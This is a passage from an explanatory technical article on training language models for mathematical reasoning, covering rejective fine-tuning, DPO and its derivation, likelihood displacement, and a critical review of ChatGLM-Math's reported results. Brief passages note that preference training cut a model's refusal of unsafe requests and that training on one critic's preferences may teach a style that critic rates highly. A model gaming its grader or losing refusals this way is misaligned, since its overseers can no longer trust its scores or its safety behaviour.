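Variety is only part of the explanation. The 65B model did not improve even with solutions pooled from four smaller models, perhaps because stronger models have less to learn from more solutions to the same questions.

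At 32 billion parameters, the ChatGLM model is about as large as the model that gained nothing from its own samples. But Xu and colleagues had removed all mathematics problem-solving from its SFT data, so it had not recently been trained on worked solutions to the questions it was answering. They also used a much larger and more varied set of questions. Both differences make memorisation less likely, and the model improved after RFT. But five to ten attempts per question probably produced few distinct solutions. Yuan and colleagues' smaller models averaged about 1.7 distinct solutions per question with six samples and 2.2 with twelve.

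### How it compares with online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new answers as it trains, and it learns from the wrong ones as well as the correct ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much these two features help. Their version of RFT, called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), works in short rounds. In each round, the model answers each of 1,024 questions four times, trains briefly on the correct answers, and moves on to new samples.

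The table compares RAFT with several alternatives by average accuracy on three mathematics tests. A program, rather than a critic, checked the final answers. Reinforce, the basic policy gradient method, used a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. PPO adds a second network that estimates the expected reward. GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, instead compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of answers and generates new pairs between rounds.

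| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved most of the improvement, finishing 4.0 points behind GRPO on the Qwen model and 2.5 behind on LLaMA. RAFT++ adds the importance-sampling correction and clips it to limit each token's influence, which reduced the gap to 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA. Adding the correction without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

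So a mismatch between the stored answers and the current policy can lower scores by a few points even when the model resamples every round. ChatGLM-Math trained for 8,000 steps on answers it sampled only once, which suggests a larger drop, but nobody has measured the effect in that case. For the same reason, RAFT's good results do not show that a single long round of RFT would come as close to GRPO.

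RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed down after about 100 rounds, and ended slightly behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The race-track policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, which falls to 0.61 if the probabilities become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Because RAFT++ imitated only correct answers, its entropy fell quickly, and the model stopped trying different approaches. A change to the clipping that kept entropy higher improved RAFT++ late in training, which supports this explanation.

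Wrong answers did not always help, however. When Xiong and colleagues removed questions with only wrong answers from Reinforce, performance improved considerably. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes mainly from ignoring these questions. GRPO does this automatically because no answer is better than the average for that question. Removing questions with only right answers made little difference by itself.

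RFT never trains on questions with only wrong answers, because there are no right answers to keep. The ChatGLM-Math filter therefore adds only the removal of questions whose answers are all right, which made little difference in this experiment. Removing them still saves training time and keeps some of the easiest material out of the data.

### The skew towards easy questions

Self-generated data favour easy questions because the model answers them correctly more often. If it tries two questions ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once, the first contributes nine examples and the second only one. Both pass the ChatGLM-Math filter because each has right and wrong answers. Removing duplicates may narrow the gap, but drawing evenly from clusters balances topics rather than difficulty.

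Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the skew toward easier questions in *Better, Faster*, using a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. They had three Qwen2.5 models answer about 8,300 questions ten times each. Even the strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten attempts on more than 500 questions, about 6%. When they divided the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, most of the correct answers came from the easier groups.

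Sampling hard questions more often would help, but it takes a lot of compute. Zhong and colleagues instead recover training material from failed attempts. A model may correctly work out that the lanes should start 7.85 metres apart, then change its answer to 3.93. Their method searches failed reasoning for the known answer, cuts the text at that point and has the model answer immediately. It cannot help if no attempt reaches the right answer. They report average gains of up to 10.9%, but for a larger method that also removes repetitive reasoning, so recovering failed attempts accounts for only part of the improvement.

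Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, keep wrong attempts in the training text by joining them with a prompt to reflect and a correct solution in a single example. They include more wrong attempts for questions that produce frequent and varied mistakes. Training on these examples beat plain RFT on several mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems. However, the wrong attempts came from a teacher model, so the result does not show that a model can learn as much from its own.

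### RFT between stages of reinforcement learning

ChatGLM-Math runs RFT straight after SFT, but some recent recipes put it after reinforcement learning, when the model is already better at reasoning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes one such recipe, which Tencent used for a model that helps robots interpret images and plan actions.

Tencent's developers used reinforcement learning to turn a supervised fine-tuned model into a stronger reasoner. That model then answered each question in a large set four times. The developers kept answers that passed the same checks as in reinforcement learning and whose reasoning a language-model critic judged coherent, free of repetition and consistent with the image. They also favoured questions on which the four answers agreed. This left about a million examples of long reasoning.

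They trained the pretrained model on these examples, together with data that give answers without long reasoning, and then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. They did not continue with the first reasoner because extending reasoning to a large number of questions through reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and because reinforcement learning had left that model with a narrow range of behaviour that further fine-tuning would have preserved. Here RFT mainly passes on reasoning that reinforcement learning has already produced, and the critic checks the quality of that reasoning after another test has established that the answer is right.

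## How does direct preference optimisation learn from the model's mistakes?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the wrong answers that rejective fine-tuning discards. It pairs each rejected answer with a chosen one to the same question.

Xu and colleagues print one such pair for the race-track question. The chosen answer subtracts the first lane's diameter, 72.6 metres, from the second lane's, 75.1 metres, and multiplies the difference by π to get 7.854 metres. The rejected answer correctly halves 72.6 to find a radius, but concludes that the starts should be 2.5 metres apart. That is the difference between the diameters, so the model probably left out the multiplication by π. Math-Critique gave this answer a score of 1.

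### From a reward to a loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the goal of RLHF with ordinary training on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps.

1. Start from that goal, the reward minus a KL penalty. For one question, with the sums running over all possible answers y, developers want the policy π that maximises

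J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

2. Solve for the best policy. Define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into J gives J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*.

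3. Turn the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β ln Z

4. Put this reward into the rule that links scores to choices, P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers belong to the same question, so they have the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. This matters because Z is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is far too expensive to compute.

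What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Writing y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

L = −ln σ( β ln [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β ln [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Each logarithm, called a log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if less probable. Training lowers L by widening the gap between the two log-ratios.

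Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on summarisation, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The method did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. None of these tasks resembles mathematics, where one answer is right and the other wrong.

### What β and the gradient do

β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the race-track answers 7.85 and 3.93 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 for everything else, and only the correct answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80. With β = 0.5 the figure is 0.92, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999.

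The gradient shows how training gets there. Let m be the number inside σ in the loss, which is β times the gap between the log-ratios. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) [∇ ln π(y⁺) − ∇ ln π(y⁻)]

The bracket raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the model gets better at separating the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical. It falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 when m is −2, where the model has the pair the wrong way round. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

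Xu and colleagues describe β as the strength of the penalty on incorrect answers. This is accurate for the first step, because β multiplies the whole gradient. Over a longer run, a large β weakens the penalty, because m grows faster and the weight shrinks sooner. With a log-ratio gap of 2, the weight is 0.45 if β is 0.1 and 0.02 if β is 2.

### How a correct answer can lose probability

The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. In this example, β = 1 and the model starts with a probability of 0.6 for 7.85 metres and 0.06 for 2.5 metres. The table compares two possible results of training.

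| | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of 7.85 (chosen) | 0 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Log-ratio of 2.5 (rejected) | 0 | −0.4 | −3 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Probability of 7.85 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Probability of 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Result B has a much lower loss, although the model now gives the correct answer 22% of the time instead of 60%. The missing probability has moved to answers outside the pair, such as 3.93.

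Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO driving both answers towards zero probability. In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average likelihood of chosen answers also fell on data the model had not trained on. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms that the lost probability moves towards answers unlike those in the training data.

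Displacement is not always harmful. A real solution is long, and the same reasoning can be worded in many ways. The correct solution in the pair may become less probable while the model reaches 7.85 metres more often, if the probability moves to other correct solutions. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement "benign", and call it "catastrophic" when the probability moves to much worse answers.

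Training could not end up at B rather than A in the simplified policy used earlier, where every answer has its own logit. A DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the chosen answer would always become more likely. Displacement happens because answers share parameters, so making one answer less likely can also make a similar one less likely.

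Razin and colleagues showed this with single-token answers. They trained models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Across all their pairs and models, the probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point.

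A toy calculation shows how this can happen. A model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its internal state, and has a similar list for every token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's logit. Suppose each list contains a single number measuring negativity, which is 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its internal state in proportion to 2 − 3 = −1, towards less negativity. If the shift is exactly −1, each logit changes by the token's number times −1, so the logit for "No" falls by 2, "Never" falls by 3 and "Yes" rises by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

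For longer answers, Razin and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair using the model's internal states as it reads the answers. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. When they used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, displacement reduced its refusal rate on one benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this.

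The problem arises naturally in mathematics, because right and wrong solutions often share most of their text. Both race-track answers use the same diameter and may differ only in a line or two. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a second reason. Under the Bradley–Terry model, preferences are a matter of degree. If the right answer always wins, the model can fit this only with an infinite gap in reward. That requires the language model to give the wrong answer zero probability, however large β is, so training keeps lowering the probability of a text that is mostly correct.

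The model's starting probability for the rejected answer matters too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes much of the trouble to rejected answers that the model was already very unlikely to write. Lowering the probability of these answers distorts the rest of the distribution, and the distortion is smaller when the rejected answer starts out likely.

GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, and it has a related problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that the probability of correct answers often barely rises under GRPO and sometimes falls. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces this to the same two kinds of wrong answer, those with low probability under the model and those that resemble right answers.

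### How ChatGLM-Math picks its pairs

Xu and colleagues sample both answers in each pair from the model produced by RFT, a choice they call critically important. The work on unlikely rejected answers helps to explain why. The model is liable to repeat a mistake it has just made, so making that mistake less likely is useful and fairly safe. Another model's mistakes might be ones that this model never makes.

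However, sampling both answers from the model does not make them less similar, and may make them more similar, because two attempts by one model probably share more wording than attempts by two different models.

The filter is almost the same as in the RFT stage. The chosen answer must score above one threshold and the rejected answer below another, and Xu and colleagues take the eligible pair with the widest gap in score. In the invented example from the RFT stage, with scores of 10, 8, 2, 9 and 1, they would pair the answers that scored 10 and 1.

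This rule uses the critic more carefully than RFT does. The flawed answer with a score of 8 passed the RFT filter, but this rule excludes it because a better answer is available. A wide gap in scores may also reduce displacement. An answer that scores 1 has gone wrong almost from the start, so it should share less text with a correct solution than an answer that scores 5. Xu and colleagues do not make this argument about displacement.

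It is less clear whether the choice of pair matters much. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew one right and one wrong solution at random for each mathematics question. Pairing every right solution with every wrong one made no substantial difference. Their checker compared only final answers, so it could not have distinguished a soundly reasoned solution from one that reached the right answer by luck.

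After filtering, 62,357 items remained for this stage:

| Source | Items | Change from the RFT stage |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 23,485 | −18% |
| Junior high school | 11,304 | −47% |
| Senior high school | 11,026 | −42% |
| College | 3,801 | −5% |
| MetaMath | 0 | −100% |
| Simulated dialogue | 12,741 | −66% |

The stage concentrates on questions the model got wrong in the earlier round, so each source contributes fewer questions as the model gets better at them. The number of college questions hardly fell, presumably because they were the hardest. Xu and colleagues list primary school among the sources that shrank the most, but it lost fewer questions, and a smaller share of its questions, than either high-school group.

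Xu and colleagues removed MetaMath for a different reason. They dropped all data from academic datasets because it brought no benefit at this stage and affected results on the other tests.

DPO training was much lighter than RFT. It ran for 500 steps rather than 8,000, with 64 examples per step in both cases, and its learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the parameters) was 20 times lower. DPO processed 32,000 examples in total, which is about half of the data if each example is one pair.

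### The cross-entropy term

Plain DPO made training unstable, so Xu and colleagues added a cross-entropy loss on the chosen answer. This is the negative of its log-likelihood, the same quantity that SFT minimises:

L_merge = λ L_DPO + L_CE, with L_CE = −ln π(y⁺)

With λ = 1, the combined loss in the earlier example is 1.20 before training, 0.75 for result A and 1.64 for result B. Result B has the lowest DPO loss, but its combined loss is higher than before training.

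The paper's definition of λ is inconsistent. In the text, λ is the coefficient of the cross-entropy term, but in the formula it multiplies the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A value of 1.5 puts more weight on separating right from wrong if the formula is correct, but more on imitating the right answer if the text is. The two readings agree only at λ = 1, so anyone reproducing the training should test both.

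They also tried β values of 0.5, 1 and 2, which they say are higher than in standard DPO because of the added term. The term does not require a high β, though. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a similar one in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and settled on a β of 0.1.

Their experiments are the best evidence that the cross-entropy term helps. They sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training question from Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the known one, so they did not rely on the model's own judgement. They then formed ten pairs per question and trained on the DPO loss plus the chosen solution's cross-entropy divided by the length of the text. This division, which Xu and colleagues' formula does not include, stops long solutions from dominating.

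| Method | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

MATH consists of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice science test. All the trained models in the table had one round of training. On GSM8K, the added term raised the score by 11.3 points. Running SFT on the chosen solutions and then plain DPO did not achieve the same gain and scored 60.3.

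Pang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely during training under plain DPO and more likely with the added term. This only partly fits the displacement account. Accuracy under plain DPO still rose by 6.2 points, so some of the displacement must have been benign. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, the likelihood of the chosen solutions barely changed under plain DPO, but the added term still improved scores, so it does more than prevent a fall in likelihood.

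When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned only on the chosen solutions, the rejected ones also became more likely, almost as likely as the chosen ones. A model that learns to imitate a correct solution to the race-track problem learns to write about lanes, diameters and differences, and a wrong solution that ends in 2.5 metres contains much of the same text. In the previous section's simplified policy, wrong answers automatically lost probability when right ones gained it. That may not happen in a real model, so DPO explicitly pushes down the probability of the rejected answers.

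Adding an SFT loss is not always the best fix. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing similar pairs worked better. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the displacement to the way DPO pushes down the probability of rejected answers, and reduces it by changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, which happened less often after they raised a small constant in their optimiser. The instability in ChatGLM-Math may therefore have had more than one fix.

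### Stored answers or fresh ones

Pang and colleagues repeated their procedure, using each new model to write the next set of solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73.1% to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the following three rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy to only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from fresh answers rather than extra data. The gains shrank partly because the questions stayed the same and partly because the model had fewer mistakes to learn from. On ARC-Challenge, the model stopped getting many of the questions wrong, so the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000.

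Lanchantin and colleagues tested how often the model that writes the answers needs updating. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied the number of training steps between updates. Offline training never updates the answer-writing model, online training updates it after every step, and *semi-online* training updates it at longer intervals. They trained separate models for mathematics and for everyday requests. The last column shows how the models for everyday requests performed on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers from two models.

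| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Generating new answers during training matters far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On Math500, all the methods except offline DPO finish within two points of each other, with standard errors of more than one point. Offline DPO improves a little over half as much as the others. The gap is wider on everyday requests, although some of the gain there may come from longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

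By this definition, ChatGLM-Math is offline. Refreshing its answers every 100 steps would have meant sampling four more times. Judging by Lanchantin and colleagues' results, this might have raised its score by several points, though their model was smaller and their checker was exact.

Lanchantin and colleagues also tried the cross-entropy term and found no benefit in online or semi-online training, where the likelihood of chosen answers was not falling much without it. The term therefore seems to correct a problem that comes from training on stored answers. Pang and colleagues' results do not quite fit this explanation, since their solutions were fresh at the start of each round. But a round could last up to 5,000 steps, so the solutions could have become outdated before it ended.

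Training on fresh answers also has a drawback. In the mathematics runs, entropy was difficult to keep high. It fell sharply in every setting except the offline one, where the measurement could not have detected a fall because the answers did not come from the current model.

These results are more favourable to DPO than those of Xiong and colleagues, whose iterative DPO scored 7.5 points lower than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two experiments used different models and data, and may have generated new answers at different intervals.

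*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the methods on a model that already scored 94.0% on GSM8K. SFT lowered the score to 87.6%, and a version of GRPO that uses stored answers lowered it to 87.3%. The score was 94.2% after DPO and 93.7% after online GRPO. Offline training can evidently harm a model that has little left to gain, though DPO seems to do less harm. But the DPO run used a tenth of the learning rate and about one-fortieth as many examples, so it may have done less harm simply because it changed the model less. The paper calls the gap only suggestive.

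### Using the written critique

All these methods reduce a judgement to a score or a choice between two answers. Like RFT, they also cannot use a question on which every attempt fails, because it supplies no chosen answer. If a model always answered 2.5 metres to the race-track question, more sampling would not produce a pair, but a critique pointing out that the difference in diameters still needs multiplying by π might.

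In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO until it stopped improving. The model still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. They then asked it to revise its failed solutions with different kinds of help. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model produced a correct revision on 7% of these questions, and adding the correct final answer did not raise that rate. With a step-by-step critique, it produced a correct revision on 55%.

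Their method, Critique-GRPO, makes this part of training:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and a judge returns a reward and a critique for each.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model revises them with the critiques in view. The method keeps a few revisions, correct ones first.
3. Training uses the original answers and the revisions together, with rewards as in GRPO. It gives extra weight to parts of the revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write on its own.

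The critique does not appear in the text the model is trained to reproduce. The model learns to give the improved answer directly, so that it no longer needs a critique first.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 32.0 across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge before training, 41.2 after GRPO, and 47.1 after Critique-GRPO with critiques from GPT-4o. With critiques from DeepCritic, the 7-billion-parameter critic that Yang and colleagues trained, it averaged 48.0. Running GRPO first and then fine-tuning on corrected solutions reached only 43.2, which is a point against pipelines with separate stages, such as ChatGLM-Math.

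It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the critiques. Zhang and colleagues added their changes to GRPO one at a time. Removing the KL penalty added 1.5 points, including revisions based on critiques added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar steps added 3.1. The last two changes depend on the revisions, so 0.6 understates the value of the critiques. Still, showing the model corrected answers helped little until training emphasised the unfamiliar steps in them.

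In the Critique-GRPO paper, Qwen3-8B, a newer model, also wrote its own critiques. It averaged 68.1 on these tests, against 63.8 with GRPO, and was only 0.2 points below the 68.3 it scored in the main Critique-GRPO experiment. The abstract reports a gain over GRPO of 16.7 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but the results table shows 60.0 against 50.0, a gain of 10 points, or three problems.

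## What did the pipeline change in mathematics and in language?

Xu and colleagues say their pipeline improved the model's mathematics and language at the same time. ChatGLM's average on GSM8K and MATH rose from 52.4 to 61.6, and its score for Chinese language rose from 7.37 to 7.80 out of 10. The mathematics gain is large and appears on every test they ran. The language gain is smaller and may have come from something other than the mathematics training.

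### What the tests measure

| Test | Content | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School-level word problems in English | Program checks the final answer |
| MATH | Competition problems in English | Program checks the final answer |
| Ape210k, Cmath | School problems in Chinese | Program checks the final answer |
| Hungarian exam | 33 questions from the 2023 national high school finals | Human markers |
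| MathUserEval | 545 open questions, mostly in Chinese | GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10 |
| AlignBench, language part | Open tasks in Chinese, such as writing and role play | GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10 |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations in English | GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10 |
| MMLU, C-Eval | Multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, in English and Chinese respectively | Program checks the choice |

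Xu and colleagues built MathUserEval themselves because they wanted questions closer to what users ask. Annotators wrote some from daily experience, and others came from university exams. The set has 342 elementary questions on arithmetic, algebra, geometry and trigonometry, and 203 advanced ones on calculus, linear algebra, probability and discrete mathematics.

The paper describes MathUserEval as outside the model's training domain, which is doubtful because simulated everyday dialogues supplied about a third of the mathematics items in the RFT stage, and the training data also included college questions. The Hungarian exam is a better test of unfamiliar material because it comes from another country and has no training set.

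### The mathematics scores

| Test | Before | After RFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| MATH | 29.0 | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| Ape210k | 78.0 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Cmath | 79.8 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| MathUserEval | 3.25 | 4.01 | 4.23 |
| Hungarian exam | 39 | 58 | 73 |

RFT produced most of the improvement. DPO added only 0.2 points on GSM8K, which is two or three questions, and 1.1 points on MATH. Xu and colleagues suggest that RFT had already taught the model much of what DPO could teach. They had also dropped the academic datasets before DPO, so that stage could do little to raise scores on tests of the same kind.

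The Hungarian exam is the exception. DPO added 15 marks there, nearly as many as RFT, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO helps the model generalise. It is thin evidence. The marks add up to 117, so a score of 73 is 62%, and a question is worth about 3.5 marks on average. DPO's contribution therefore amounts to roughly four questions. Two people marked each answer and a third settled disagreements, which makes the marking more trustworthy than GPT-4's, but the exam is still short. (The text of the paper gives the RFT score as 57 instead of 58.)

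Every score comes from one run with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This removes randomness from sampling but not from training, and Xu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. They also report the best DPO result from up to nine combinations of λ and β, but don't say which data they used to choose it. If they chose it by test scores, the DPO column is slightly too high.

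The MathUserEval baseline is uncertain too. It is 3.25 in the main results but 3.39 in the breakdown by topic, although GPT-4 supposedly graded both. The total gain is therefore 0.98 or 0.84. Xu and colleagues report a 24% gain, which fits the higher baseline, whereas the lower one would give 30%. The 0.14 gap between the baselines is more than half of what DPO added on this test.

It is also larger than the finished model's lead over GPT-4-0613, an OpenAI model from June 2023, which scored 4.14. That lead came entirely from elementary questions, where the ChatGLM model scored 4.01 and GPT-4-0613 scored 3.34. GPT-4-0613 led on advanced questions, 5.33 to 4.59.

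### How much of the gain was catching up?

Xu and colleagues left mathematics out of the starting model's SFT data because they could not tell how much mathematical fine-tuning other open models had received. This gave them a clean starting point but artificially handicapped the model, so part of the improvement was in ability that an ordinary chat model would already have had.

The 32-billion-parameter starting model seems to have been weak in mathematics for its size. It scored only three or four points higher on GSM8K and MATH than ChatGLM3-6B-Base, a model from the same family with about a fifth as many parameters. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a report on the whole family, gives the smaller model's scores as 72.3 on GSM8K and 25.7 on MATH. The comparison is rough because the models may have been prompted differently in the two reports.

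Xu and colleagues ran one experiment that helps separate catching up from the benefit of the method. They fine-tuned the same base model on MetaMath alone, and it reached 77.9 on GSM8K and 35.6 on MATH. RFT beat that model by 4.5 and 3.9 points, compared with 6.6 and 10.5 points over the stripped model. The MetaMath run used different questions, in English only, so the remaining lead reflects the choice of data as well as the critic's filtering.

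### Which questions improved?

The biggest improvement on MathUserEval was in probability, where the score rose from 3.13 to 5.20. Calculus rose from 4.04 to 5.22. Discrete mathematics and geometry each gained less than 0.4. RFT raised the geometry score only from 2.51 to 2.57, and DPO then raised it to 2.90. Each topic has only 45 to 113 questions, so the differences between topics are less certain than the overall rise.

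Xu and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty, using the average score that 24 models had obtained on each. RFT helped at almost every level, but most on questions with an average score between 4 and 6. DPO helped most on somewhat easier questions, with averages between 5 and 7. This may be because DPO needs one good answer to each question, even though this stage concentrated on the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues similarly say that DPO consolidates what the model has already learned.

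Accuracy improved least on long questions. On a 500-question sample of MATH, it rose by 15 percentage points for short and medium-length questions but only 6 for long ones, from 20.8% to 26.8%. On GSM8K, it rose by about 8 points for short and medium-length questions and 4.5 for long ones.

Some weaknesses remained after training. The model scored 23% on MATH questions that include a diagram, which it received as drawing code, compared with about 40% on the whole test. It also made arithmetic slips of up to 5% with long decimals. In one published example, two factories produce goods worth 500 million and 400 million forints, and their output grows by 5% and 6% a year. The model had to tabulate their output and prove that the gap between them is not shrinking. Xu and colleagues blame the failure on a multiplication that gave 448.24 instead of 449.44. But the model had already made an error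 in the previous year's figures, when it subtracted 424 from 525 and got 21. It still correctly concluded that the gap was growing, so checking only the conclusion would have missed both errors.

### What happened when they removed data

Xu and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the data missing. In the table below, "everyday" data are the questions from realistic scenarios and "academic" data come from existing benchmarks. Math-Critique, rather than GPT-4, graded MathUserEval in these experiments.

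| Training data | MathUserEval | Ape210k | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath only | 2.80 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 35.6 |
| RFT, all data | 3.74 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 39.5 |
| RFT without everyday data | 3.29 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 36.0 |
| RFT without academic data | 3.72 | 75.8 | 81.0 | 36.2 |
| RFT without either | 3.29 | 85.9 | 74.8 | 27.6 |
| RFT and DPO, all data | 4.37 | 89.4 | 82.6 | 41.0 |
| RFT and DPO, no mathematical pairs | 4.14 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 37.8 |

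The everyday questions also helped on GSM8K, an academic test, where the model scored 5 points lower without them. Removing the academic data lowered the model's score on MATH by 3.3 points but hardly affected its score on MathUserEval.

One Ape210k score in the table looks wrong. Removing either kind of data cut the score by more than 11 points, but removing both cut it by only 1.1. Xu and colleagues say they used 500 questions for this column, but a score of 85.9% would then mean 429.5 correct answers, which is impossible. The MATH score of 39.5% has the same problem and matches the main results, so the table probably mixes scores from samples of different sizes.

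The last two rows matter most for the language question. Xu and colleagues describe the model in the final row as using general DPO data, meaning pairs that were not about mathematics. Those pairs alone raised the MathUserEval score from 3.74 to 4.14, nearly two-thirds of the DPO stage's total gain on that test. But the model did slightly worse than the RFT model on GSM8K and MATH, where a program checks the answer. Adding the mathematical pairs brought the GSM8K score back to the RFT model's level and the MATH score slightly above that model's.

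So general preference training led the critic to rate answers higher, but it didn't produce more correct final answers on the English tests. It may have improved the explanations, or it may have taught the model a style that the critic rates highly, such as greater detail.

The size of the DPO gain also depends on the grader. On MathUserEval, the gain was 0.63 when Math-Critique graded the answers and 0.22 when GPT-4 did. Math-Critique had also chosen the pairs for DPO, so the model was trained on the preferences of the same judge that later graded it. The two graders agree with human marks about equally well, so GPT-4's smaller figure is safer to use.

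### The language scores

AlignBench's language score is the average of six categories.

| Category | Before | After RFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental language tasks | 6.84 | 6.37 | 7.14 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | 7.02 | 6.95 | 6.90 |
| Open-ended questions | 8.08 | 8.03 | 8.37 |
| Writing | 7.37 | 7.71 | 8.41 |
| Role play | 7.70 | 7.97 | 8.09 |
| Professional knowledge | 7.27 | 7.54 | 7.90 |
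| Average | 7.38 | 7.43 | 7.80 |

(The main results give the first two averages as 7.37 and 7.42.)

The average score hardly changed after RFT, but fundamental tasks fell by 0.47 while writing, role play and professional knowledge each rose by about 0.3. DPO then raised fundamental tasks above their original score. Chinese understanding fell at both stages, by 0.12 in total, which is small enough to be noise. Writing accounts for about 40% of the overall gain, which is surprising for a pipeline built around exam problems.

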